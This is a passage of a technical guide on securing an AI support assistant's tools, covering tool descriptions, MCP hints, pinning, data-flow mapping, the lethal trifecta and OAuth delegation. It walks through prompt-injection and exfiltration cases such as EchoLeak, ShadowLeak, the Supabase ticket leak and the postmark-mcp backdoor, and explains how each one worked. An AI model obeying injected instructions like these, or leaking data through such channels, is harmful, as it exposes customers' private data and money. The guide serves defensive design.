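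This description states the purpose, the side effect, the exclusions and what a failure means in about 375 characters. The security guidance from Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a tool description and 150 for a parameter description. The description leaves out the 30 days and the 100 euros because including them would create another copy that somebody could forget to update.

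Chrome's best practices advise against negative wording such as "Don't use this tool for weather", because a well-written description should make the tool's limits clear, but they give no measurements to support this. Leaving exclusions out of a payment tool's description seems risky. The shop can still follow the spirit of the advice by stating what the tool refuses and who handles those requests, without giving the model orders. If the model overlooks a refusal, the code still enforces it.

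| Question about a refund | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call have the right form? | Nothing checks | Schema |
| Does the order belong to this customer? | Model's reading | Tool's code |
| How much does the shop pay? | Model's reading | Tool's code |
| Has the shop already refunded this item? | Model's reading | Tool's code |
| Is the refund within the period and the limit? | Model's reading | Tool's code |
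| Does the customer want a refund at all? | Model's reading | Model's reading |
| Which item does the complaint concern? | Model's reading | Model's reading |
| Which reason fits the complaint? | Model's reading | Model's reading |
| Is the complaint true? | Nothing checks | Nothing checks |

An injected instruction in a ticket could still lead the model to propose a refund. In the first version, that refund could have been for any order and any amount. Now refunds are limited to the price of items the same customer recently bought, up to the monthly limit.

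### Testing the wording

Since some questions still depend on how the model interprets the description, the shop should measure how much the answers change with the wording. A developer writes 10 paraphrases of the description and tests each with `issue_refund` first in the tool list and again with it last, which gives 20 combinations. The developer runs the same 50 requests through each combination, or 1,000 runs in total. In 30 of the requests the customer is due a refund, and in the other 20 the customer only asks how refunds work. The payment system is a test copy, so no money moves.

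In a hypothetical test of 20 combinations, with 50 calls each, the model chooses correctly in 940 of the 1,000 calls, or 94%. It chooses correctly in only 36 of 50 calls (72%) with the worst combination, and averages 95% with the other 19. A developer who saw only the overall average could ship the worst description without knowing it.

The types of error matter as well. Of the 14 errors in the worst combination, 11 are missed refunds, which an employee will probably notice. The other three are payments to customers who only had a question, and the tool's code would allow them if the orders qualified.

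The worst of 20 results will look bad partly by chance. If every combination had a success rate of 94% and the calls were independent, there would be a 44% chance that at least one combination scored 43 out of 50 or lower. A score of 36 is far too low to be explained by chance. If the gap is smaller, the developer should run the worst combination again with new requests before drawing conclusions.

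The shop should probably keep the best paraphrase, but a large spread between paraphrases suggests that the choice is fragile, and the next model may favour a different one. It is then worth looking for another decision to move into code, such as requiring an employee to mark the ticket as a refund case before the host offers the tool. The July 2026 revision of MCP also recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order, to improve caching. A fixed order makes the shop's test results easier to reproduce, although it doesn't remove the model's preference for tools in certain positions.

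### MCP's four hints

An MCP server can attach annotations to a tool, including four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour. The host can use them to decide, for example, whether to ask the user before a call. Model Context Protocol defines them as follows:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true |
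| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are cautious, so a host should assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems.

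The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post on the history of the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The protocol's developers decided to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

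The defaults support Hosmer's position more than the compromise suggests. Any non-default value makes the tool look safer. If a host applies the defaults strictly, an untrusted server's hints can only be reasons to loosen its precautions, and the host has no grounds for accepting them. Some hosts are less strict, and in those an accurate `destructiveHint: true` may still produce a useful warning.

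Annotations are more useful when the same company runs both the host and the server. The shop wrote `issue_refund` and can keep its hints accurate, so the host can use them to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. This is the most common use of annotations, according to the same blog post.

Even annotations written in good faith can create false confidence. `search_web` changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint: true` is correct, but a query can still send a customer's address to an outside company. A host that runs all read-only tools without asking would allow this unless it also checked `openWorldHint`. For `issue_refund`, a careful developer could set `destructiveHint` to false, because the definition contrasts destructive changes with additive ones and a refund only adds a payment to the accounts. A host that asks for approval only before destructive actions would then issue the refund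 without asking.

WebMCP has hints that cover these gaps better. Under Chrome's security guidance, websites should set `consequentialHint` on significant or irreversible actions, such as transferring money, and `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return text from users or outside sources. Both hints make the agent more careful, so it can follow them even on a site it doesn't trust, but it can't treat a missing hint as a sign of safety. WebMCP's `readOnlyHint` has the same weakness as MCP's.

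Chrome's advice on that weakness is mixed. Its guidance for agent developers warns that websites may write malicious tool definitions, but also tells agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise (Chrome for Developers, 2026). A malicious site could set that hint to avoid a confirmation prompt. A better rule, from the documentation for agent-browser, a tool that lets agents operate a browser, is that hints from a page cannot bypass the host's own confirmation policy.

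WebMCP is still a proposed standard, which websites can test in a public trial from Chrome 149 onwards (Chrome for Developers, 2026). MCP's hints may also change, because an interest group at Model Context Protocol is discussing whether to add hints that vary between calls and hints on tool replies.

On balance, annotations are worth setting, and worth using to decide when to ask the user for confirmation if the server is trusted. However, the MCP blog post reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed. If a user installs a stranger's server, the stranger's annotations may therefore remove some confirmation prompts.

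### When an approved tool changes

The shop approves a tool after reading its description. With a remote server, the host downloads that description repeatedly, and the supplier can change it at any time. An MCP server should announce changes to its tool list, but only subscribed clients receive the announcement. Each list comes with a suggested lifetime, five minutes in the specification's example. A new description could enter the model's context a few minutes after the supplier writes it, without anyone at the shop having read it. The list may also depend on the caller's access rights, so an employee may receive tools that the administrator never saw.

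The host can prevent this by pinning the description. At approval, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. The hash should cover the name, title, description, both schemas and the annotations, in a fixed order so that harmless rearrangements don't change it. The host recomputes the hash whenever it downloads the tool list. If the hash differs, the host withholds the tool and shows a person the old and new versions side by side. It shouldn't keep giving the model the old text, because the tool may now do something else.

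A version number protects less than a hash does, because the supplier can change the tool without changing the number. The code behind the tool can also change while the description's hash and version number stay the same.

This gap mattered in September 2025 for users of `postmark-mcp`, a server that let AI assistants send email and was distributed through npm, a public registry of software packages. The email company Postmark confirmed that the package was a fake made in its name. Its author published 15 versions to build trust, then in version 1.0.16 added code that secretly blind-copied each email to an outside address.

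According to *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, by the security company Snyk, the only notable difference between the harmless version 1.0.15 and the malicious 1.0.18 was the code that added the blind copy, so a hash of the tool's description would probably have stayed the same. A policy check in the host would not have caught the extra recipient either, because the server added it after the call had left the host. The model received an ordinary success message. The version numbers were no help because they were inconsistent. Inside the package published as 1.0.18, one file gave the version as 1.0.14, and the server reported its version as 1.0.0.

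Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. This one turned malicious after about two days. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and, guessing that 20% of them were in active use, estimated that about 300 organizations were affected.

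Because `postmark-mcp` ran on the user's own machine, users could have pinned the code by recording a hash of the whole package and refusing automatic updates. Pinning would have protected anyone who had installed version 1.0.15. Anyone who first installed the package two versions later would have pinned the backdoor, so somebody has to review the code before pinning it.

If an outside company runs `send_email` on a remote server, the shop has no package to hash, but it can compare the mail service's record of recipients with the addresses in the shop's log of calls. A blind copy would show up as an address that no call contained, provided the shop gets the record directly from the mail service and not through the tool.

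## Mapping where user data goes and sending less of it

The new `issue_refund` pays only what the shop owes a customer, but it doesn't control where that customer's home address goes after `get_customer` puts it into the context. To trace the address, the shop has to look at its tools together, along with everything else that receives or keeps text. A data-flow map lists these places and the routes between them.

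### How to draw the map

1. List the sources, stores and exits. A source supplies text to the context, a store keeps text after the conversation ends, and an exit passes text to someone outside the host. Some parts have more than one role.
2. For each source, write down who can put text into it.
3. For each store and exit, write down who can read it. "The company that runs our mail server" is a useful answer, and "internal" is not.
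4. Draw a line from every source, through the model's context, to every exit that the host offers in the same session. The model can copy any part of its context into any call, so the line belongs on the map unless code blocks it.
5. Add the slower routes through memory, logs and caches, where text saved today can turn up in another context next week.
6. Mark each line along which private data could reach somebody who shouldn't have it, and write next to it which code prevents this. An instruction to the model doesn't count as code.

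The map has to record each location separately because the repairs differ. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish leaks from context, retrieval stores, logs, memories and tool outputs, among others. They point out that access rules on a retrieval store do nothing for a secret that a developer has pasted into the system prompt. (Whose access rights the store should apply is a question of authority, which the next section covers.)

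For the support assistant, the first three steps give this table:

| Part | Role | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Source | Anyone who can open a ticket | Support staff |
| Customer records | Source | The shop, and customers in some fields | Support staff |
| Web results | Source | Anyone who publishes a page | Anyone |
| Refund policy | Source, store | The staff who maintain it | Support staff |
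| Search query | Exit | The model | The search company |
| Refund call | Exit | The model, in three fixed fields | The payment service |
| Email | Exit | The model | Whoever owns the address in the call |
| Answer on the screen | Exit | The model | The employee, and any server that the page contacts |
| Memory | Source, store | The model, through the host | The model, in later conversations |
| Logs | Store | The host | Developers, and the company that stores the logs |
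| Cached tool replies | Source, store | The host | Any session that receives the stored reply |
| Error messages | Source, exit | The tools | The model, the logs and any monitoring service |

If an outside provider runs the model, that provider also receives the whole context with every request.

Error logs and caches, like search queries, are easy to overlook when mapping where user data goes. A database error may quote the record that caused it, and the host then copies that record into the logs. If the cache stores replies under only the tool's name, an employee who opens one customer's ticket could get another customer's record.

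User data can leave the system through the answer on the screen, because the answer can contain links and images. A web address can include almost any text, and the server at that address receives the text when somebody clicks the link or the browser loads the image. *Trust No AI* (2024) lists several products with this weakness. Amazon fixed it in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer turning addresses into clickable links.

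### Harmless tools, harmful session

Suppose somebody opens a ticket to get another customer's home address. A reviewer who looked at `read_ticket`, `get_customer` and `send_email` separately would find nothing wrong, because support staff do all three things every day.

In one session, though, the text of the ticket could lead the model to look up the other customer and email that customer's record to an address in the ticket. All three calls are well formed, so they pass their schema checks. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in research on multi-step attacks, where each call can look harmless although the sequence is unsafe.

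The problem gets worse when users connect tools from different suppliers. Model Context Protocol mentions a demonstration in which researchers combined a calendar server, a malicious event description and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The calendar's supplier could not have known about the code tool. Model Context Protocol therefore treats risk as a property of the session, not of any one server.

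### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers commonly use two tests to find such combinations. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He advises people who combine tools themselves never to have all three at once. He doesn't trust filters to make the combination safe, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks would still fail by web security standards.

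Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this test. An agent (a system in which the model picks its own tool calls) should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state, meaning that its calls alter something, or communicate externally.

Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent can still do a task that needs all three properties, but only if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them.

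The support assistant has all three. The shop can give up one of them, with these results:

| Property given up | Change to the assistant | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| [A] | It reads only text written by staff | It can no longer read tickets |
| [B] | It loses customer records and payments | It can only answer general questions |
| [C] | An employee approves every refund and email | It can still do most of the work |

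Giving up [C] is the only practical choice, and it affects more than the two obvious tools. `search_web` also communicates externally, because the model writes its own search queries. Meta's example of a travel assistant has the same problem, which Meta solves by letting the assistant open only URLs returned by trusted sources, never ones it builds itself.

An agent's configuration may also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. The support assistant could first search for a product recall. The host would then withdraw `search_web` and open the customer's record. The switch has to last for the rest of the session because the web page stays in the context and could still influence the model.

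### What the two tests miss

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If a customer writes a ticket that persuades the assistant to issue an undeserved refund, the shop loses money even though no private data has left. Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed Meta's rule because it includes changes of state. He also thought a paper published the same month strengthened the case for the rule. Its 14 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and beaten most of them in over 90% of attempts.

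Meta's diagram marks the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. Willison later objected that this combination can be unsafe even when the agent has no access to anything private or sensitive. A supporter of the rule could reply that any system in which an agent can do real damage is by definition sensitive, so the agent has [B] as well. That reply works for a payment system but less well for an agent that posts on the shop's public forum. Nothing there is secret, but a stranger's text could still make the agent publish spam under the shop's name. The shop should therefore apply a stricter rule than Meta's and check every change of state that untrusted text can influence.

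Memory also complicates Meta's rule, which applies to one session at a time. On Monday the assistant reads a ticket and saves a note about it. On Tuesday the host loads the note into a session that reads no tickets but can open records and send email. Neither session seems to have all three properties, yet the second can send private data out and now contains a stranger's words. Meta does not specify whether saving a note counts as changing state. The safest approach is to treat any note from a session with untrusted content as untrusted too.

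Neither test helps much against mistakes that happen without an attack. An assistant that reads only staff-written text can still email a record to the wrong customer, and Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that its rule doesn't solve. Meta also warns that people may confirm a request without reading it. As a hypothetical example, if staff had to approve each refund and each email for 1,000 refund tickets a month, they would have 2,000 approvals to review and would probably stop reading them closely.

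Both tests also treat access to private data as a yes-or-no question. Access to one customer's order counts the same as access to the whole customer database, although leaking the database would be far worse.

A host can apply a rough version of these tests in code. Model Context Protocol gives the example of blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. More precise enforcement requires tracking the data as it moves between components.

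### Leaks in 2025

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read the emails and files its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain this data by sending the user an email. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the system could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Text in the email led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential details in the image's address. The user's program loaded the image without the user clicking anything, which sent the details to the attacker.

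*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three barriers that failed. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed the email. A filter that removes outside links from answers recognized only some ways of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request.

Each of these barriers was meant to detect something harmful on its way in or out. Copilot had no barrier to keep a stranger's email out of the context that held company files. The case also shows why the map needs more than a list of tools. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a reviewer who looked only for a sending tool would have found no way for data to leave.

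Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and mention reports of an option to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customer attacked through the flaw.

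Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use. That seems too strong, since the evidence is a demonstration by researchers, and similar demonstrations already existed. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw in the same product from February 2024, in which an email led Copilot to search the inbox and put what it found into a link. The user still had to click the link. EchoLeak was new in that it needed nothing from the user beyond an ordinary question. Microsoft had fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Security found another way to send data out through the same channel.

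ShadowLeak was a vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources to answer a question. It affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions could lead the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and open an outside web address containing that data. Nothing prevented an agent with inbox access from opening a web address it had written itself. The request came from the service's own machines, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the case is not evidence of real victims.

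A third case is GitHub's official MCP server, which gives a model access to software projects. Willison describes it as all three parts of the trifecta in one package. The server could read problem reports that anyone can file on a public project, read private projects, and publish what it had read there by submitting proposed changes. A rule against combining servers from different suppliers would not have helped, because this server alone was enough to expose private data.

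Willison observes that vendors usually fix such leaks by closing the exit. This is often the quickest effective fix, since an attacker who injects text can't steal data that has no way out. But vendors can close only the exits they control, so the fix doesn't cover a new exit created when a user adds a tool from another supplier.

### Tools that received too much

Data can also go to the wrong place without an attacker. In June 2023, Iqbal and colleagues tested two ChatGPT plugins, PDF Exporter, which turned a conversation into a PDF file, and Reflect Notes, which let users look back on their exchanges with ChatGPT. Both plugins received the conversation text on their own servers, and in the PDF Exporter test, this text included the user's login details.

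PDF Exporter's privacy policy stated that the plugin collected no personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its specification to limit or remove such information. Reflect Notes claimed end-to-end encryption but received the conversation unencrypted. The researchers classified 35 plugins as collecting user data, including plugins that required an account, which allows a company to connect what a user types with an email address.

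As Iqbal and colleagues recognize, an exporter needs the text it exports, but it doesn't need a password that the user typed an hour earlier. The host could have let the user select a passage, or made the PDF itself without sending anything. The plugins' input fields accepted any text, so the schema check would not have rejected the password.

A check for the lethal trifecta wouldn't have flagged these plugins in a conversation without untrusted content. The data went to a company the user had chosen, for a purpose the user had asked for, but there was too much of it.

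### Ways to send less

Sending less data reduces the damage if a leak occurs, though it doesn't remove any of the three abilities in the trifecta. The shop can make five changes.

A tool can return only the fields a task needs. Suppose a customer record has 30 fields, including a date of birth and notes from past complaints. Refunding a kettle requires only the order lines, the delivery date and any earlier refunds, so `get_customer` returns those and leaves the rest in the database.

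References can replace values. `send_email` no longer has a field for the address. The host identifies the customer from the open ticket, as it does for `issue_refund`, and adds the address after the model has written the message. The model can write a placeholder such as `{first_name}` without seeing the name. `get_customer` also relies on the ticket and opens only the record that belongs to it.

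With these references, the code blocks the theft described above, because the model can neither look up another customer nor email a stranger. They also help if somebody opens a ticket in another customer's name, since the email then goes to the real customer's address. Data can still leak through `search_web` or the links in an answer, so the host has to restrict both.

Software can redact text before the model reads it. It can replace card numbers and phone numbers with placeholders fairly reliably because they have a regular form, but it will miss private details that don't, such as a customer's explanation that she was in hospital when the parcel came. It can also remove text the assistant needs. For example, a filter for five-digit postcodes would delete order number 55120.

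The host can keep memory separate for each task. If the assistant handles tickets from 40 customers in one long conversation, the context for the last ticket includes data about the other 39, and text in the first ticket can affect how the model handles all the others. The host should start a new context for each ticket and save only notes that a later ticket from the same customer might need.

The shop can also delete data sooner. At 1,000 tickets a month, two years of logs contain 24,000 tickets, while one month of logs contains 1,000. The shop needs some of this information for longer, for example to compare the recipients in its log with the mail service's record. It can keep the name of each tool, the time and the recipient, and delete the ticket text.

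### When a flow of data is proper

Somebody still has to decide which data a task needs. A fixed list of "private" fields doesn't settle this, because whether a fact is fine to share can depend on where it's going. For example, a courier needs the customer's address, but a search company doesn't.

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, for example in confidence.

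The customer tells the shop's support staff about her hospital stay to explain why she reported the damage late. An employee may use this to decide on the refund. If the assistant saves it to memory and another employee later sees it while recommending products, the flow no longer fits the terms on which she gave the information, even though the information and the company are the same. The theory doesn't supply the norms, so the shop still has to write them down, and people may disagree about them.

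### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, tried to have a language model make these judgments. They considered a personal assistant that holds a user's data and answers questions from a third party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. In an attack the researchers call context hijacking, a dishonest third party can invent circumstances that would make it proper to share, say, the user's medical history. The attack resembles phishing, and training a model to resist it is hard because in some settings the assistant should share that information.

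Their design uses two models. The first, called the minimizer, sees the user's task *t* and the full data *U*, and selects the data that the task needs:

`U_min = M(t, U)`

The other model talks to the third party. It answers each question *q* using *q*, *t* and *U_min*, and has no access to *U*. The minimizer finishes before the third party asks anything and never receives text from the third party. A manipulative question can therefore extract at most what is in *U_min*. If an honest third party needs more, the system asks the user.

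To test this, the researchers generated 20 fictional user profiles with 26 fields each, from name to medications, and wrote eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a doctor's questions. Gemini Ultra labelled which fields were appropriate for each task, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. They then asked for each field in separate multiple-choice questions, both plainly and with a manipulative addition that Gemini had written.

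They compared AirGapAgent with an ordinary agent, which had the full profile and an instruction to protect it. The main comparison used 20 fields and six tasks in which the right answer was fairly clear:

| Model | Private data withheld under attack: ordinary agent | AirGapAgent | Needed data shared without attack: ordinary agent | AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
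| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Without an attack, the ordinary agent with Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of the private data, so one manipulative question cut its protection by more than half. AirGapAgent's protection barely changed with that model, but it also withheld 11.3% of the data that the task needed, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary agent.

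The results are weaker in more realistic conditions. With all 26 fields, all eight tasks and free-form answers, AirGapAgent on Gemini Ultra withheld about 84% of the private data under attack, compared with 31% for the ordinary agent. Leaving out a field also doesn't always hide its contents, because an email address often reveals a name.

The minimizer also needs a specific task. When it received only the general area, such as "health", instead of the specific task, the share of private data that AirGapAgent withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6% on average, even without an attack.

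The models in this experiment are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well choose fields better. The separation doesn't depend on the model's skill, but it requires *t* and *U* to be trustworthy. The shop can't assume its own data is, because customers fill in part of their records and a minimizer that reads the ticket could follow an injected instruction.

In later work, Jing and colleagues' MCIP applies contextual integrity to MCP, and AgentSafe organizes data in a hierarchy so that cooperating agents share less of it. Other designs separate the component that reads untrusted text from the one that chooses actions, which protects the choice of actions as well as the data.

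A simpler minimizer is probably better for the support assistant. Bagdasarian and colleagues rejected a lookup table of permitted fields because a personal assistant handles too many situations for anyone to list, but a support desk handles far fewer. The employee can choose the ticket type from a menu, and the shop's code can then return a fixed set of fields for that type, whatever the ticket contains. If the model needs another field, the employee decides whether to release it.

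## Deciding whose authority a tool call uses

The host now takes the customer from the open ticket, so the model can't request a refund for anyone else. But whether the payment system behind `issue_refund` accepts the call still depends on whose authority the call uses.

So far the tool has applied one limit to everybody, 100 euros per customer per month. Suppose, with invented figures, that this is only the limit for an ordinary support employee. A team leader may refund up to 500 euros per customer per month, and a temporary worker may answer tickets but not issue refunds. The shop can connect the assistant to its systems in three ways:

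| Arrangement | Name in the payment records | What a misled assistant could do | How the shop withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The assistant | Anything it may do for any employee | It disables the account for everybody |
| The user's full credentials | The employee | Anything the employee may do | It changes the employee's password |
| Authority delegated for one task | Both | What the open ticket requires | It cancels one permission, or waits for it to expire |

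### A shared service account

A service account is a login that belongs to a program. Because team leaders also use the assistant, its account must allow refunds of up to 500 euros. When the temporary worker asks for a refund on the 40-euro kettle, the payment system receives a valid request from an account with sufficient rights, and pays. The assistant has acted as a confused deputy for a colleague, without any prompt injection. The payment records list only the assistant, so they don't show who requested the refund.

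The host could check the worker's role before each call. This can work, but a single missing check gives every employee the rights of a team leader.

An attacker can also exploit the extra rights. Oso's *Why LLM Authorization is Hard*, a blog post from a company that sells authorization software, describes a demonstration with the MCP server of Supabase, a database platform. Somebody opened a support ticket that contained instructions for the agent. The agent later reviewed the ticket and copied the contents of a sensitive table into it. The agent could read that table because its database account had more rights than the job required.

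### The user's full credentials

If the assistant logs in as the employee, the payment system applies the right limit. Oso suggests that the Supabase agent could have avoided the leak by taking on its user's permissions. That would have helped only if the user could not read the table, because a developer with full access to the database would have given the agent full access too. Oso also considers a user's full permissions too much for an LLM, which can misunderstand a request and act on it very quickly.

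Two of the ChatGPT plugins from June 2023 managed users' servers through SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine. Iqbal and colleagues found that ChatSSHPlug asked users for their password or private key. AutoInfra1 asked them to add its public key to the list of keys their server accepts, and then to share the server's address. In the worst case, either plugin's developer, or anyone who broke into that developer's systems, could have taken over the user's server.

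AutoInfra1's method was somewhat safer. Its users kept their own keys secret and could end the plugin's access by deleting one line from a file. ChatSSHPlug's users would have had to replace the password or key to end its access, and a copy would have remained in the conversation. Iqbal and colleagues recommend that platforms support such tasks without exposing critical credentials, for example through OAuth.

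Full credentials are still an easy choice for MCP servers that run on the user's own machine. These servers normally take a password or key from the machine's settings, and it can carry all the permissions of the person who put it there.

### Authority for one task

The third arrangement follows a rule that Oso describes as the overlap of three sets of permissions:

`effective authority = user's rights ∩ assistant's grant ∩ task's needs`

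The system allows an action only if it belongs to all three sets. Suppose the shop grants the assistant refunds of up to 250 euros per customer per month. An ordinary support employee then opens ticket 4417:

| | Refunds | Customer records | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee may | Refund up to 100 euros per customer per month | Read every record | Write to anyone |
| The assistant may | Refund up to 250 euros per customer per month | Read order lines, delivery dates and earlier refunds | Write to customers |
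| The ticket needs | 40 euros for the kettle | This customer's record | A message to this customer |
| All three allow | 40 euros for the kettle | Those fields of this customer's record | A message to this customer |

If the kettle had cost 120 euros, the tool would have to refuse the refund. It shouldn't pay 100 euros instead, because the rule can block an action but not change it. The tool would also refuse the 40 euros if the customer had already received 70 that month, since the employee would have only 30 left.

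A team leader could refund the 120-euro kettle through the assistant, but would have to refund a 300-euro coffee machine personally, because that amount exceeds the assistant's own limit. The temporary worker can't get a refund through the assistant at all.

The shop already has records of what its employees and the assistant may do. Determining what a task needs is harder. Oso gives the example of a user asking an assistant to "clean up" old expenses, which could mean archiving, deleting or hiding them. The shop can use the ticket type that the employee picks from a menu, and an injected instruction can't change that choice. A general-purpose assistant has no such menu, so its developer may have to rely mostly on the user's and the assistant's permissions.

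Rights can also change before a task runs. An employee might schedule a monthly job and leave the company a week later. The host should therefore compute the intersection at every call, not just when somebody creates the job.

### Delegated access with OAuth, step by step

OAuth is a set of standards that lets a person authorize a program to use a service without giving the program their password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. MCP uses OAuth for servers that hosts reach over the web, but authorization is optional in the protocol.

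Suppose an outside company runs the server for `send_email`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the host gets access as follows:

1. The host calls the mail server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply tells the host where to find the authorization server, which issues tokens. The reply should also name the scope that the call needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `mail:send`.
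2. The host identifies itself to the authorization server and opens that server's page in the employee's browser.
3. The employee logs in there and approves the request. This is the consent step, and the host never handles the password.
4. The browser brings a code back to the host, which exchanges it for an access token. The host must also present a secret that it created earlier, so a stolen code is useless on its own.
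5. In steps 2 and 4, the host names the mail server as the service it wants to use. If the authorization server supports this feature, it binds the token to that server.
6. The host attaches the token to every request. The mail server must check that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this mail server and that its scopes cover the call.
7. The token expires. The host may also have received a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the employee again.

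Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from a leak. Short lifetimes also make revocation take effect sooner. When the employee withdraws consent, the authorization server can stop issuing tokens, but an existing one may continue to work until it expires if the mail server doesn't check for revocation at each call. If tokens last ten minutes, it will expire within ten minutes of the withdrawal.

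The model doesn't need any of these tokens, so the host should store them outside the context and attach them after the policy check.

### Why a tool server must not pass the token on

The mail server may need to call a second service, such as an address book. MCP forbids it from forwarding the host's token, although that would be the simplest method. The server has to obtain a separate token from the authorization server that the second service uses.

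Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why a server should not forward the tokens it receives. If the address book receives a forwarded token, its logs may show the wrong sender, and limits that depend on the sender may fail. The risk is greater when several services accept the same token. If the shop's payment service accepted tokens meant for the mail server, an attacker who broke into the mail company could use them to issue fraudulent refunds.

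The ban doesn't ensure that the second service applies the employee's rights. If the mail server calls the address book through its own service account, it may become a confused deputy. To avoid this, the mail server needs a token that represents the employee, or it has to check the employee's rights itself.

Consent can fail in a similar way when one MCP server connects many hosts to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent page for later requests, even one from an attacker's host. The attacker could then reach the user's data. Model Context Protocol therefore requires the MCP server to get the user's consent separately for each host.

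### What a scope leaves open

The scope `mail:send` lets the assistant send any message to anyone, any number of times. Ticket 4417 requires only one message to one customer, but the scope doesn't limit the assistant to that message.

A token could in principle list every permitted recipient or record. Oso argues that such a list would either outgrow the token or need constant updates to match the database. In practice, developers use scopes for a coarse first check and let the application that holds the data decide about each record. Oso sells software for this second check, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. Whether an order belongs to the customer in the open ticket is a fact in the shop's database, which a fixed permission name can't express. (Rules on the arguments of each call can narrow a scope further, as the next section explains.)

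One common mistake listed in Model Context Protocol is for a server to rely on a token's scopes without checking the user's rights itself. A server that holds something like a shopping basket should store it under the user ID from the verified token and reject any other user who presents the basket's identifier.

In early May 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, introduced an MCP server that let assistants such as ChatGPT query its customers' projects, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. On 4 June, Asana identified a bug that might have let users of the server see other organizations' data. The data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

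Asana took the server offline and repaired the code. Its status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the outage on 5 June as maintenance and mentioned a bug on 16 June. In an email that UpGuard quotes, the company asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

The exposure did not involve an outside attacker, and a consent page wouldn't have prevented it, because consent covers what a user's assistant may request, not whose data the server returns. A server with many customers should take the organization from the verified token, never from an argument the model supplies, and use it to filter every database query and cached reply.

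### What changed in MCP in July 2026

Model Context Protocol describes six authorization proposals in the July 2026 revision. One of them only clarifies where hosts find an authorization server's metadata. The others, together with a change to how hosts register, have these effects:

- The host must check who issued an authorization response. A host may deal with many authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a code from an honest one. The host now records the expected issuer beforehand and rejects the response if it names a different one.
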